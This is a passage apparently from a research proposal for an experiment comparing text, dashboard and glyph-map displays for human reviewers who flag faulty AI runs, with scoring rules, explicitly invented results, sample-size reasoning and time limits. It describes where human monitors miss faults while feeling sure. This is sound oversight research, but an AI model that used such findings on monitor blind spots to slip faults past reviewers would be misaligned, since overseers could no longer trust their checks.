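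Readers know the scoring rule, for example that they lose 20 points for a missed fault and 1 for an unnecessary flag. They get no feedback until the end, because feedback after each answer would make them more reluctant to flag anything. After each batch, the program selects six runs, including any faulty ones, and readers estimate how likely each is to be faulty, from 0 to 100 per cent. The program also prompts them now and then to say whether they were thinking about the task. This helps to separate people who saw a fault and dismissed it from people who weren't paying attention.

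Invented results for the three main groups show why all of these measures are necessary:

| Average per reader | Text | Dashboard | Glyph map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults flagged, of 4 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Sound runs flagged, of 196 | 4 | 10 | 30 |
| Total cost | 60 | 58 | 70 |
| Faults missed while sure that the run was sound | 0.9 | 1.9 | 0.6 |

Here the glyph map finds the most faults but costs the most, because its readers also flag many runs that have no faults. The dashboard costs the least, by a small margin. However, its readers miss 2.4 faults and feel sure of their judgement on 1.9 of them, so rechecking the runs they felt unsure about would recover few of the missed faults. A team that has time to recheck runs might reasonably prefer the glyph map.

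With 80 readers each judging four faulty runs, the experiment yields 320 such judgements per display. If readers catch about half the faults and every judgement is independent, the margin of error for the difference between two displays is about 8 percentage points. It would be nearer 11 if differences between readers and between runs doubled the variance. The experiment could therefore detect a difference of 15 points but would probably miss one of 5.

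The study also needs to vary the time limit. A batch contains about 25,000 words of text, and at 240 words a minute a person can read a tenth of it in ten minutes. People given the text will probably do badly under that limit, and the proposal for visual oversight is meant for situations like this, where reviewers can't read everything. A second version should allow about an hour and three quarters per batch, enough to read everything, with fewer batches and more readers. If people do better with text than with visualisations at that limit but worse at ten minutes, intermediate limits would show how much time a reviewer needs before reading becomes the better choice.
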